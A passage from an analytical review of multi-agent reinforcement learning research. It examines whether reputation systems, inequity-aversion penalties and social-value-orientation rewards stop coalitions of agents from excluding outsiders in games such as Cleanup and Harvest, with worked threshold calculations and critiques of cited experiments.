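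*Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (Smit and Santos, 2024) examines all 256 norms that can be built from these inputs. Its analysis of stable behaviour shows that the minority cannot sustain cooperation even among its own members when the majority defects, although a majority can continue to cooperate while the minority defects. Learning agents reached fair cooperation under fewer norms than the stability analysis alone would suggest.

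### Agents that assign reputations

In these studies, the researchers chose the norm. Ren, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let agents learn how to judge one another. In their method, Learning with Reputation Reward (LR2), each agent has one policy for deciding whether to cooperate and another for rating its neighbours. An agent's reputation P is a running average of its neighbours' ratings, between 0 and 1, and it changes how much of the agent's game reward counts in training:

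reward = game reward × [β + (1 − β)P]

If β is 0.5, for example, a point earned by an agent with a reputation of 0 is worth half as much as one earned by an agent with a reputation of 1. Agents learn to give ratings that make their neighbours behave in ways that benefit the rater. They also incur a penalty for disagreeing with other agents' ratings of the same neighbour, and a moderate penalty worked best.

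Ren and colleagues placed 400 agents on a grid, where each played the prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. Mutual cooperation earned each player 1 and mutual defection earned 0. In a mild version, a lone defector earned 1.1 and its partner lost 0.1. Agents that based their decisions only on neighbours' past actions ended up never cooperating. Agents that could see reputations but whose rewards did not depend on them cooperated 95% of the time, and LR2 agents always did. In a harder version, where a lone defector earned 1.3 and its partner lost 0.3, only LR2 agents cooperated, doing so 98% of the time. Visible reputations alone therefore sustained cooperation only when the temptation to defect was weak.

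LR2 could be an alternative to masking because it gives agents a reason to judge one another by conduct. But the agents had no group labels, so these experiments don't show whether they would rate outsiders fairly. The agents also couldn't exclude one another, because each always played with the same four neighbours. The clusters of cooperators that formed on the grid reflected behaviour rather than group membership.

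Adding groups could change what the agents learn. LR2 trains agents to use ratings for their own benefit, and two guards in an orchard might benefit from rating each other well and every newcomer badly. The penalty for disagreement would then push a third guard to do the same. The ratings would look like a consensus about conduct even though they recorded who belonged to the coalition.

A fixed norm is not necessarily a safe alternative. Ren and colleagues report that predefined norms did not promote cooperation among learning agents on their grid, whereas in the Amsterdam studies any two agents could meet. Stern-Judging's success may therefore depend on how agents meet.

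### When markers help agents coordinate

Markers can also be useful when they reveal nothing about conduct. Suppose red agents have learned to pass each other on the left and blue agents on the right. If colours are visible, two strangers of the same colour can follow their shared habit, and mixed pairs can adopt a rule such as "follow the red custom". If colours are hidden and each agent keeps its own habit, mixed pairs will collide.

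Visible colours help here only because there is more than one convention. If everyone passed on the left, nobody would need to see colours. Masking agents from the start of training may encourage them to settle on one convention, but masking them after two have formed makes collisions more likely.

Agents sometimes need a marker because they have to do different things. In Chicken Coop, each pair used the agents' index numbers to settle who played hawk and who yielded. In a strict hierarchy, the hawk earns 5 and the agent that yields loses 2, an average of 1.5 per agent per game. If agents cannot identify one another and all play hawk with the same stable probability, 5 in 13, the average falls to about −0.77. The lowest-ranked agent does better than the −2 it earned in the hierarchy, but every other agent does worse, including the second-lowest, which had earned −0.6.

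A shared random marker could avoid this trade-off. Before each game, the designer could give the two players different random numbers and show both numbers to both players, and the player with the lower number would yield. Neither player would gain by breaking this rule alone. Each would yield half the time and earn 1.5 on average, as much as the average agent in the hierarchy, but no agent would be permanently at the bottom. However, both players must see the same numbers, so the separate shuffling for each agent that prevents a "favour your own colour" convention would also prevent this one.

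### Hiding groups but keeping records

A compromise is to hide agents' groups but leave their individual records visible. This would preserve the information that norms such as Stern-Judging need. Contributors could still withhold help from free-riders, but agents could not directly favour their own group. Hiding groups should also reduce the difference in learning speed that appeared under Shunning. An agent that cannot see groups learns one response to everyone with a good reputation, so its many encounters with insiders also teach it how to treat outsiders.

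Whoever assigns reputations must also be unable to see groups. Smit and Santos point out that biased norms can lead to inequality even when agents ignore groups in their decisions. For example, suppose that everyone helps everyone at first, but an agent gets a good reputation only if its latest recipient was in its own group. With groups of 45 and 5, about 90% of majority agents and 8% of minority agents would have good reputations. If agents then started to help only partners with good reputations, they would help majority agents about 11 times as often as minority agents without seeing anyone's group, because reputation would act as a proxy for it.

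Groups must also share information about conduct with each other. Smit and Santos describe a 2023 model by Kessinger and colleagues in which agents act on reputations rather than group identity. In that model, cooperation can collapse if information about individuals stays within their own group.

Even an unbiased record could help insiders form a coalition if it is too detailed. A list of everyone an agent has helped would largely reveal its alliances. An exact running total of its cleaning could identify it almost as reliably as a name, especially if totals change slowly between encounters. Distinguishing five co-players takes at least log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits. A good-or-bad rating provides at most one bit, so it cannot identify all five, but it can still divide them into two groups.

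Agents also need a fair opportunity to earn a good record. If reputation depends on sharing apples, outsiders with no apples cannot earn a good one, and insiders can cite their poor records as a reason to keep them out. Records also support cooperation only when other agents benefit from acting on them. In Cleanup, any agent can clean, but a good cleaning record would not help an outsider if the agents guarding the orchard gained more by keeping the outsider at the river.

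Newcomers are also a problem because they have no record. If agents treat unknown partners as bad, every newcomer starts out excluded, and under Stern-Judging an agent that helps one damages its own reputation. If agents treat unknown partners as good, a free-rider can escape its bad reputation by returning under a new identity, if the system allows that. Where agents cannot change identity, giving newcomers a good starting reputation avoids both problems, although each newcomer may exploit a partner once before its reputation falls.

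## Do rewards that penalise unequal outcomes protect outsiders?

Hiding identities and keeping records change what agents know about one another, but insiders still benefit from exclusion as long as it brings them more apples. Inequity aversion changes the reward itself by penalising an agent for earning less or more than its co-players. Insiders that keep an orchard to themselves would then lose reward because outsiders earn much less.

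### How the penalty works

The formula comes from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. It helps to explain why most people who are free to keep a sum of money in an experiment give part of it to someone else. In their 2018 paper, Hughes and colleagues adapted it for learning agents. If N agents earn rewards r₁ to r_N, the utility of agent i is

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

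Agent i receives its own reward, rᵢ, minus two penalties. The penalty for earning less is α times the total amount by which richer co-players are ahead, divided by the number of co-players. The penalty for earning more is calculated the same way, using β and the amounts by which agent i is ahead of poorer co-players. Hughes and colleagues liken the first aversion to envy and the second to guilt.

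This version assumes that everyone receives their rewards at the same moment. In Harvest, an agent that eats an apple at step 100 would be ahead for a single step, then behind if a co-player ate at step 101. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare smoothed rewards, which add each new reward to a fading total of earlier ones:

eᵢ(t) = γλeᵢ(t − 1) + rᵢ(t)

Here γ is the discount factor and λ is another number that the designer chooses. If their product is 0.9, an apple counts for 0.9 one step later and about 0.35 after ten steps. The agent then learns from

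uᵢ(t) = rᵢ(t) − α/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(eⱼ(t) − eᵢ(t), 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(eᵢ(t) − eⱼ(t), 0)

The 2018 paper prints the last term with the index j on both smoothed rewards. This is evidently a misprint, since comparing agent j with itself could not show whether agent i is ahead. The original utility subtracts agent j's reward from agent i's. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) and *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) use the same order in the smoothed version.

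### What the penalties achieved

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents in Cleanup and Harvest, with the beam that takes 1 point of reward from the shooter and 50 from the target. The best results came from a penalty weight of 5 for earning less than others and 0.05 for earning more.

Aversion to earning more than others solved Cleanup, but only when most of the group had it. When all five agents had it, two of them consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, and the total return was high. The penalty works well here because an agent that is ahead can quickly reduce its lead by cleaning, which grows apples for the others. Aversion to earning less than others did not help in Cleanup, since fining an idle agent does not make cleaning more attractive.

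The results were reversed in Harvest. Aversion to earning more brought only a small improvement, even when all five agents had it. But a single agent averse to earning less could sustain the orchard by fining those that over-harvested. This was very wasteful, because each fine takes 51 from the group's total return, as much as the group gets from eating 51 apples.

Hughes and colleagues then delayed the penalties, and the benefit disappeared in both games. They conclude that the penalty serves as an early warning. Over-harvesting brings apples at once but does its damage later, so a penalty that arrives with the apples helps the agent learn about the harm, which it would otherwise learn slowly or not at all.

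A penalty for unequal outcomes may need to be larger to stop exclusion than to stop overharvesting. An agent that strips a patch of apples eventually loses by it, so even a small penalty can steer it towards a policy that also brings it more apples. Insiders that guard an orchard may never lose by doing so, in which case the penalty has to be larger than their gain from exclusion.

A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to this situation. In a two-player game called Dictate apples, one agent starts with all the apples and the other, in a separate room, has none. The owner can press a button that sends its uneaten apples to the other room. Ordinary agents had no reason to press it and didn't. Agents averse to earning more than the other player pressed it significantly more often, even though they could only lose apples by doing so. The penalty can therefore make an agent give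 up a resource to one that has nothing, at least when the owner has no fellow insiders to consider.

### Does the poorest agent gain?

Mohamed and colleagues retested the method of Hughes and colleagues and reported what the poorest agent earned. They also tried a variant in which agents cannot see one another's rewards. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from its own experience, then uses what it has learned to estimate the others' rewards from what it sees them do. It also estimates what each other agent is about to earn, so a cleaner counts as better off while its apples are growing.

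| Poorest agent's return in Cleanup | 3 agents | 5 agents | 7 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 48 | 5 | 5 |
| Penalty based on true rewards | 216 | 96 | 11 |
| Penalty based on estimates, with look-ahead | 160 | 252 | 100 |

The original method helped the poorest agent in small groups, but with seven agents its result was too uncertain to distinguish from the result without a penalty. The variant did much better in the larger groups. With five agents, each took about a fifth of the apples.

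The poorest agent in Cleanup usually earns little because it spends its time at the river, not because others guard the orchard. Its position still resembles that of outsiders who clean while insiders eat. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) found that inequity aversion can improve that position without changing who does the work. In their two-agent version of Cleanup, an equality score rose from 0.34 to 0.60, although the pair cleaned no more than selfish agents did. The main change was that the agent in the orchard left more apples for the other. Both agents cleaned in only two of ten runs, or three of ten in an easier version.

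### How large must the penalty be?

Suppose again that three insiders earn 10 each and three outsiders earn 2. An insider is 8 ahead of three of its five co-players, so its average lead is 24/5, or 4.8, and its utility is 10 − 4.8β. In an equal split, every agent earns 6 and incurs no penalty. The insider therefore prefers the equal split only if

β > (10 − 6)/4.8 ≈ 0.83

With N agents, the threshold is (N − 1)/N regardless of the size of the gap or the number of outsiders, provided the total harvest stays the same. The threshold rises if sharing reduces the harvest, which can happen when more agents in the orchard leads to more over-harvesting. If an equal split gave each agent 4 apples instead of 6, the weight would have to exceed 1.25.

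Without smoothing, a weight of 0.05 would take only 0.24 from the insider's utility of 10. But smoothing makes each reward count repeatedly. A reward of 1 adds 1 to the smoothed total now, γλ at the next step, (γλ)² at the one after, and so on, for a sum of 1/(1 − γλ). If rewards arrive steadily, smoothing therefore multiplies the weight by this sum. The table shows the effect on a weight of 0.05.

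| γλ | Weight multiplied by | Effective weight | Insider's utility under exclusion (6 in an equal split) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 9.8 |
| 0.891 | 9.2 | 0.46 | 7.8 |
| 0.94 | 16.7 | 0.83 | 6.0 |
| 0.96 | 25 | 1.25 | 4.0 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 2.5 | −2.0 |

A weight of β = 0.05 is enough to stop insiders from preferring exclusion when γλ exceeds 0.94. Demir and colleagues set γ to 0.99 and λ to 0.9, so γλ is 0.891. Insiders would then still prefer exclusion at β = 0.05, and the designer would have to raise β to about 0.09.

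The calculation changes if apples are so scarce that each one has faded from the smoothed totals before anyone eats again. Any agent that eats, insider or outsider, is then briefly ahead of all five co-players and incurs β/(1 − γλ) in penalties per apple. If these penalties are below 1, insiders still gain from every extra apple and prefer exclusion. If they are above 1, no agent gains from eating, so no weight would make the insiders prefer to share.

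Mohamed and colleagues saw a similar collapse in Cleanup. When they strongly penalised agents for earning more than others, agents that could see one another's true rewards stopped eating, and their groups harvested nothing in any tuning run. The researchers suggest that an agent that has just eaten seems far ahead of one that is cleaning, even though the cleaner will soon have apples of its own.

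### Why a coalition is harder to shift than a lone guard

The threshold of 0.83 comes from comparing two outcomes for the whole group, but independent learners cannot agree to change together. Suppose one insider gives an apple to one outsider. The insider's reward falls by 1, and its lead shrinks by 2 over that outsider and by 1 over each of the other two outsiders. Its average lead falls by 4/5, so giving up the apple is worthwhile only if β exceeds 1.25.

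| Insiders | Outsiders | Weight needed before one insider gains by sharing alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1 | 2.5 |

The penalty is least effective when five agents shut out one. Each insider compares itself mostly with other insiders, so the outsider's poverty hardly affects the insider's utility.

A designer who adds the penalty after a coalition has formed needs a larger β than one who includes it from the start. In an equal split, an agent that takes one apple from a co-player gains 1, but moves 2 ahead of that agent and 1 ahead of the other four. Its average lead rises by 6/5, so taking the apple is worthwhile only if β is below 0.83. A β between 0.83 and 1.25 is therefore enough to keep agents sharing if they already do, but too small to make three insiders stop excluding others.

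Aversion to earning less strengthens the coalition further. An insider that gives away an apple falls 1 behind each of its two partners. With α at 5, this lowers its reward by another 2, and β would have to exceed 3.75 for sharing to increase its reward. A designer who wants insiders to share might therefore do better to leave out this aversion.

If β is set too high, above 1.67, an insider would gain by leaving an apple uneaten even if nobody else got it. Agents may find it easier to learn to eat less than to learn to let others in, and the gap would then close without helping the outsiders. These thresholds come from the formula with steady rewards, not from experiments, and real learners would also have to discover each change by trial and error.

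### Who is in the comparison?

The penalty disappears if the formula compares insiders only with one another. In the example, all three insiders earn 10, so there is no difference to penalise, however large β is. Hughes and colleagues avoid this by letting every agent observe the smoothed rewards of all the others at every step. An agent outside a simulation may not have that information.

In Demir and colleagues' local version, each agent keeps an estimate of how well every co-player is doing. It updates the estimate when it can see that co-player, and otherwise copies the most recent estimate held by any agent it can see. In their Harvest experiments, the average age of these estimates quickly fell to a low level. But guards that keep outsiders out of sight would also cut off this information, and insiders who see only one another may keep passing on an old estimate from when the outsiders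 were still eating well.

Estimating rewards from behaviour raises a different problem. In Mohamed and colleagues' variant, an agent looks ahead to estimate what it would earn in its co-player's position. An insider that can always walk into the orchard might not expect the guards to fire if it stood where an outsider stands, so it would overestimate how well off the outsider is. In Cleanup, the variant also stopped working when agents could see only a 15-by-15 window around themselves, which Mohamed and colleagues attribute to the look-ahead.

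When agents have unequal abilities, a penalty meant to reduce inequality can push the poorer group out of the harvest. Demir and colleagues trained ten agents in a version of Harvest where five earned 0.5 per apple and five earned 1.5. With ordinary inequity aversion, using weights of 3 for earning less than others and 0.05 for earning more, the low-reward agents stopped moving and the high-reward agents collected the remaining apples.

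Demir and colleagues attribute this to the large penalty that low-reward agents received for falling behind. The formula alone does not explain why they stopped, because each extra apple would have narrowed the gap. Perhaps the penalty depended so heavily on the richer agents' actions that the low-reward agents could not learn how their own affected it.

To correct for unequal abilities, the researchers measured each agent's smoothed reward against its own past range:

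êᵢ = (eᵢ − lowest eᵢ so far) / (highest eᵢ so far − lowest eᵢ so far)

They also gave advantaged agents larger weights and used the local estimates. Together, the three changes made the two groups behave more alike and kept both harvesting. They didn't test the changes separately, so the contribution of each is unclear.

This correction could hide exclusion that has lasted since the start of training. Suppose an outsider's smoothed reward has ranged from 0 to 2 and an insider's from 0 to 10. When each is at its highest, both score 1, and the insider incurs no penalty. The formula treats the outsider's low earnings as the most it can achieve, even though the guards' behaviour keeps them low. An outsider that had once eaten freely would have a higher maximum, so its later exclusion would still show.

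### Fines as a means of exclusion

Hughes and colleagues' explanation of why fines helped in Harvest assumes that the fines fall mainly on agents that over-harvest. They expect this because agents may be able to avoid fines by cooperating, and because agents that fine others have reason to leave one another alone to avoid retaliation. But the risk of retaliation could equally hold together a coalition whose members spare one another and fine everyone else.

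The formula does not take conduct into account. An agent averse to earning less than others can raise its utility by reducing the reward of any richer co-player, even one that has done no harm. In a game called Take apples, one agent started with twice as many apples as the other, which could press a button to remove them. Agents averse to earning less pressed it even though they gained no apples. At the orchard, a guard that spends its time at the entrance may have eaten less recently than a newcomer that slipped past and harvested with restraint. If the difference is large enough to outweigh what the guard loses by firing, the guard has a reason to fine the newcomer.

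Once the insiders are well ahead, the same aversion gives outsiders a reason to fire. Suppose an outsider with a return of 2 fines one insider. The outsider loses 1 point and the insider's return drops from 10 to −40, which reduces the outsider's average shortfall from 4.8 to 4.0. With α at 5, this reduction outweighs the lost point, and the outsider's utility rises by 3. Such fines might make insiders lose more from exclusion than they gain, but they might also start a conflict that leaves everyone worse off.

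Such conflict may have occurred in Mohamed and colleagues' test of Harvest with seven agents. With the penalty for unequal outcomes, the total return averaged −1,935, compared with 211 without it. Only fines could have produced that loss. The runs varied so much that the average is a poor guide to a typical group. The poorest agent averaged −771 with the penalty and 28 without it. The best result for the poorest agent, 31, came from a control that only rescaled each agent's own reward, without regard to the others.

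Insiders can also use fines without any inequity aversion. If a visit to the orchard would bring an outsider 5 apples, a 10% risk of a fine cancels the expected gain. Once outsiders have learned to stay away, the number of fines falls almost to zero and the group's total return recovers, but the outsiders still get no apples. An experimenter who took the lack of fines as a sign of peace would miss the exclusion. Since a fined agent stays in the orchard, fines keep out only agents that have learned to avoid them. A held-out partner with a fixed policy might go on eating.

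Aversion to earning more than others makes fining an outsider less attractive. In the example, one fine increases the insider's average lead by about 9.4. With an effective weight of 0.83, this lowers the insider's reward by about 8, in addition to the 1 it loses for the shot. But this extra penalty applies only when the guard fires, not when the threat alone keeps outsiders away.

A penalty for causing harm would address this more directly than a penalty for being ahead. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, tested such a penalty in a game where one agent chooses between a safe payoff and a lottery for itself and a partner. The chooser loses reward only if it picks the lottery and the partner gets less than the lottery's average. They set the penalty's weight at 1.118 using happiness ratings from 40 people, but the standard error was 7.39, too large to tell whether the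 true value differs from zero. The test had only two agents and one training run per weight. A similar penalty at the orchard would reduce a guard's reward for each outsider it drove away, but the designer would have to work out what that outsider would otherwise have earned.

### Agents that give way

Hughes and colleagues describe agents that are averse to earning more than others as "quite exploitable". Such an agent gives up some of its lead, but a selfish co-player has no reason to do the same and can take what the first agent leaves.

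Their theoretical model lets us calculate how many agents must already be cooperating for cooperation to be the better short-term choice. In a large group, a defector's lead over each cooperator equals its short-term gain from defecting, and the penalty averages that lead over the whole group. If a share x of the group cooperates and the penalty has an effective weight of β, the defector loses βx times its gain. Cooperating is therefore better in the short term only if βx is greater than 1. With an effective weight of 1.25, more than 80% of the group must already be cooperating. With a weight of 1 or less, cooperating is never better in the short term.

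The same weakness affects who is excluded. The penalty can restrain an averse agent when it is an insider, but doesn't help it when it is an outsider, because an agent with the lowest return is not ahead of anyone. If averse agents share an orchard with selfish ones, the averse agents are more likely to give up their places. A designer who gives the penalty to only some agents may therefore be choosing which ones will be excluded.

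### Removing the penalty

Some added rewards help an agent learn without changing which policy is best. One example is potential-based shaping, which rewards an agent for reaching a promising state and takes the reward back if it leaves. Wei and colleagues note that researchers have proved this for only a small class of added rewards. Inequity aversion can stop profitable exclusion only by changing which policy is best. When the designer removes the penalty, the insiders again gain 4 apples each by excluding outsiders.

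A frozen policy would go on sharing, but if training continued without the penalty, exclusion could return at very different speeds. An agent that can defend a room alone gains as soon as it tries, so it might relearn exclusion quickly, while two guards that depend on each other might take much longer. Hughes and colleagues also point out that an agent carries out a new selfish strategy badly while still learning it, which can discourage an initially cooperative agent from switching. Exclusion might therefore return slowly because it is hard to coordinate or learn, not because the penalty has a lasting effect.

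In Harvest, removing the penalty for earning less than others could also deplete the apples. The agent that fined over-harvesters did so because of this penalty. Without it, each fine would only reduce the agent's reward by 1, so it would probably learn to stop fining, and the others could start to over-harvest again.

Hughes and colleagues did not remove the penalty and continue training. An experimenter could do this by lowering β in small steps and training the agents at each level until their behaviour settles. According to the formula, agents that share equally should start to gain from exclusion when the effective weight drops below 0.83. A comparison group could learn to share the same orchard without the penalty, for example because their beams did not work. Both groups would then get working beams. If the penalised agents kept letting outsiders in well below that weight, and for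 longer than the comparison group did, the penalty would have changed more than the immediate incentive.

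## Do rewards that value others' gains prevent coalitions or create them?

A designer can make an agent value what others gain instead of penalising unequal rewards. The effect on outsiders depends on whose gains the agent values. An agent that values everyone's gains may no longer have a reason to exclude outsiders, but one that values only its fellow insiders' gains has an extra reason to guard the orchard for them.

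The idea of rewarding agents for others' gains comes from psychology. According to interdependence theory, people in a game act on how they value the payoffs, including what others receive, rather than on the payoffs as given. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma two cooperators earn 2 each, two defectors earn 0, and a lone defector earns 4 while its partner loses 2. A selfish player does better by defecting, whatever its partner does. A player that values its partner's payoff as much as its own counts mutual cooperation as 4, a lone defection by either player as 2, and mutual defection as 0, so it always does better by cooperating. Psychologists call a person's preferred balance between their own and others' outcomes their social value orientation (SVO).

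### A target angle

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turned SVO into a reward for learning agents. They describe how rewards are distributed by an angle:

θ = arctan(r̄₋ᵢ / rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the agent's own reward and r̄₋ᵢ is the average reward of all the others. The angle is 0° if only the agent earns anything, 45° if it earns as much as the others do on average, and 90° if it earns nothing while they do. Each agent has a target angle, θˢᵛᵒ, and learns from

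Uᵢ = rᵢ − w × |θˢᵛᵒ − θ|

The weight w sets the size of the penalty for missing the target in either direction. McKee and colleagues call agents with a target of 0° individualistic, those with 45° prosocial and those with 90° altruistic. They smooth rewards over time, as Hughes and colleagues did for inequity aversion.

### What the average conceals

Suppose again that three insiders earn 10 each and three outsiders earn 2 each. For each insider, the other five agents earn an average of 5.2, so its angle is arctan(0.52), or about 27.5°. The angle, and therefore the insider's reward, would be the same if each of the other five earned 5.2 and nobody was shut out.

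The insider's reward is also the same whether it helps an outsider or a fellow insider, since giving one apple to either raises its angle to 31°. An insider with a target of 45° could meet it exactly by keeping 6 apples and giving the other 4 to its two partners. The partners would then have 12 each, and the outsiders would still have 2 each.

Its partners would then be even further from 45°, so they would have more reason to give apples away if they had the same target. If all six agents meet a target of 45°, each earns exactly the average of the other five. This is possible only if all six earn the same, which rules out exclusion. But the agents might miss the target, because the penalty for missing it depends only on the ratio of rewards. The penalty is the same whether an insider gains 4 apples by exclusion or 400, so a large enough gain outweighs it.

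Higher targets can even lead outsiders to accept exclusion. An outsider that earns 2 while the others average 6.8 has an angle of 73.6°, so with a target of 75° it has almost exactly the distribution it prefers. An insider with a target of 30° is also close to its target, so a group of such insiders and outsiders would incur very little penalty under complete exclusion.

Agents cannot all meet a high target at once. In a group of five, an agent meets a target of 75° when the others earn, on average, 3.7 times as much as it does, which leaves it about 6% of the harvest. If all five took only that much, more than two-thirds of the apples would go uneaten, so some agents have to miss their target for the rest to be eaten.

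### Uniform and mixed populations

McKee and colleagues tested their reward in Cleanup and in HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest where apples grow in separate patches. They trained populations of 30 agents and drew five for each episode. In each game, 12 populations had a uniform orientation, four at each of 0°, 45° and 90°. Another 80 were mixed, with targets drawn from normal distributions with means from 15° to 75° and standard deviations from 5.6° to 11.3°.

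| Population | HarvestPatch: total return | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: total return | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| Uniform, 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform, 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 15° | 553 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Mixed, mean 30° | 659 | 0.94 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
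| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The uniform altruists had the highest total return in HarvestPatch and the lowest equality. Their equality score of 0.29 is the score a group would get if 29% of its agents shared the whole harvest equally and the rest got nothing. McKee and colleagues explain that most of the altruists worked for the others, while a few specialised in taking the reward, against their own preferences. This split is expected from the arithmetic of high targets.

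Unequal returns alone can look like exclusion, but the poor agents may have given way voluntarily. An experimenter could test this by replacing one of them with a selfish held-out partner. If the rich agents let it eat, they had not been excluding anyone.

The prosocial agents divided the HarvestPatch apples almost equally but harvested little more than selfish agents did, and in Cleanup they harvested almost nothing. A target of 45° rewards an even split, and agents can split an orchard's apples just as evenly whether they strip it together or conserve it.

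McKee and colleagues conclude that diversity helps. In HarvestPatch, the median agent earned 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones. In Cleanup, it earned 14.4 and 4.2. I don't think this comparison establishes their conclusion, because the mixed and uniform populations also differ in their average orientation. Where the averages match, at 45°, mixing made little difference to the totals. The best results came from mixed populations with a mean of 75°, but McKee and colleagues trained no uniform population at 75°, so stopping short of complete altruism may have helped more than variety did. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of targets went with a slightly higher median return in HarvestPatch when the mean was high, but there was no significant effect of this kind in Cleanup.

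They then examined one successful mixed population in each game, both with a mean target of 75°. In HarvestPatch, agents with higher targets more often spared the last apple in a patch and stayed further from other agents. Spreading out protects the apples much as territories do, but here the more altruistic agents kept their distance without having to drive anyone off. In Cleanup, an agent with a target 10° higher cleaned about 17 more units of pollution per episode. The most altruistic agents therefore did the most unrewarded work, although rewards in populations of this kind were fairly equal overall.

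### Adding up everyone's gains

A simpler way to make an agent value others' gains is to add those gains to its reward. Suppose an insider's reward is a weighted average of all six agents' returns, with a share c of the weight on the three outsiders. Its reward is then 10(1 − c) + 2c under exclusion and 6 under an equal split, so it prefers exclusion whenever c is below one half. More generally, if the total harvest stays the same, insiders gain from exclusion until the outsiders' share of the weight reaches their share of the population.

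An agent can care about everyone and still have no reason to admit outsiders. If it puts half the weight on itself and spreads the rest evenly over the other five agents, the outsiders together get 30% of the weight, and exclusion is worth 7.6 to it, compared with 6 for an equal split. If it weights all six agents equally, both outcomes are worth 6, so it gains nothing from excluding outsiders or from letting them in. It would then prefer to keep them out if admitting them reduced the total harvest even slightly.

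The term SVO also covers this kind of reward, which can cause confusion. Mohamed and colleagues' version adds the agent's own outcome, multiplied by cos φ, to the others' average outcome, multiplied by sin φ. At 45°, the two outcomes count equally. In the example, they sum to 15.2 under exclusion and 12 under an equal split, before both sums are multiplied by 0.71. The agent therefore prefers exclusion, whereas a 45° target in McKee and colleagues' formula penalises it. With six agents, φ would have to exceed 78.7° for the agent to give any one of the other five more weight than itself.

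Mohamed and colleagues also trained agents with a purely benevolent term, which rewards an agent when the others' average outcome rises. In Cleanup, groups of five such agents with access to one another's true rewards harvested 1,530 apples, the most of any method tested. The poorest agent in these groups earned nothing all run. The richest ate a third of the apples and did almost no cleaning, while the two poorest did 96% of it.

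The researchers report Nash welfare, a form of geometric mean that equals the average return when everyone earns the same and falls towards zero when anyone earns nothing. The benevolent groups averaged about 300 apples per agent, but their Nash welfare was only 70. Groups with inequity aversion based on estimated rewards collected about 12% fewer apples but had a Nash welfare of 270. In Harvest, too, almost all the extra apples gained from access to true rewards went to one agent.

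Benevolence doesn't lead agents to take turns either. In Escape Room, another game in the study, some agents must take a penalty of 1 to pull a lever so that others can leave through a door and earn 10. With every method that solved the game, the same agents took the penalty in every episode. A running record of who had been ahead in earlier episodes made agents share the penalty, but their return fell to about a quarter of the best possible.

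Wei and colleagues used a formula that combines concern for others with a preference for equality. It is a weighted average with one more parameter, ρ:

u = (Σⱼ wⱼRⱼ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Rⱼ is agent j's return and wⱼ is its weight. When ρ is 1, the formula gives an ordinary average. As ρ falls, low returns count for more, until only the lowest one counts. The table applies the formula to an insider in the example.

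| ρ | Equal weights on all six agents | Half the weight on itself, the rest spread evenly | Weight only on insiders | Equal split, with any weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 10 | 6 |
| 0 (as a limit) | 4.5 | 6.2 | 10 | 6 |
| −1 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 10 | 6 |

With ρ at −1, even an agent that favours itself prefers an equal split. Wei and colleagues found that concern for others encouraged agents to contribute, while the preference for equality encouraged mutual contributions. Their Cleanup groups had only two agents, so no coalition could form. In the third column, the important one for exclusion, outsiders have no weight, so no value of ρ can make the insider care how little they have.

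### Concern that stops at the edge of a group

Rewards that value only insiders' gains can help a coalition form by giving a member a reason to do work that benefits its partners but not itself. Suppose two agents each eat 6 apples when nobody guards the orchard. If one stands guard at the entrance, it eats 2 and its partner eats 14. A selfish agent won't guard, because it would lose 4 apples. If the two share their rewards equally, guarding raises each agent's reward from 6 to 8.

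Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, tested reward sharing of this kind. They divided 30 agents into teams whose members each received the team's average reward, then paired agents at random for a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent could see its partner's team but not its partner's identity. An agent that cooperated lost 1, and its partner gained b.

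With five teams of six, agents quickly learned to cooperate with teammates. When b was 2, they defected against everyone else. When b was 5, they learned to cooperate with non-teammates too, although this still lowered their team's reward. So concern for teammates alone can lead to either favouritism or general cooperation. When b was 5, the loss from helping outsiders may have been hard to detect, because each act of help lowers the team's average by only 1/6 and teammates' simultaneous games can change that average by much more. If so, further training might bring the favouritism back.

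In *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (2022), the same researchers let agents combine three kinds of concern:

reward = ψ × own reward + φ × team average + ω × population average

The three weights sum to 1. We can use this formula to work out when an agent gains by helping someone it knows is an outsider. With the same 30 agents and b at 5, helping lowers the agent's own reward by 1 and its team's average by 1/6, and raises the population's average by 4/30. Even with no weight on its own reward, the agent gains only if ω is above 56%. With b at 2, ω has to be above 83%. If agents followed their incentives exactly, a small weight on the population's average would not outweigh a large weight on the team's.

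Yet Radke and colleagues found that six agents in Cleanup earned more when they shared rewards within two teams of three, or three teams of two, than when all six shared. Some populations with mixed concerns earned over 30% more than under full sharing. *Learning to Learn Group Alignment* (2023) suggests why. Agents that shared everything settled on three cleaners and three pickers, while team-focused agents found the better division of two cleaners and four pickers. When agents that began with full sharing could adjust their own weights, they also reached this division, and their average reward rose from 264 to 320.

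That work assigns full sharing an equality score of 1 by definition, because every agent receives the same reward in training. But an agent that spends every episode at the river gets the same shared reward as one that spends every episode eating apples, so a study of exclusion would have to count the apples each agent eats rather than its shared reward.

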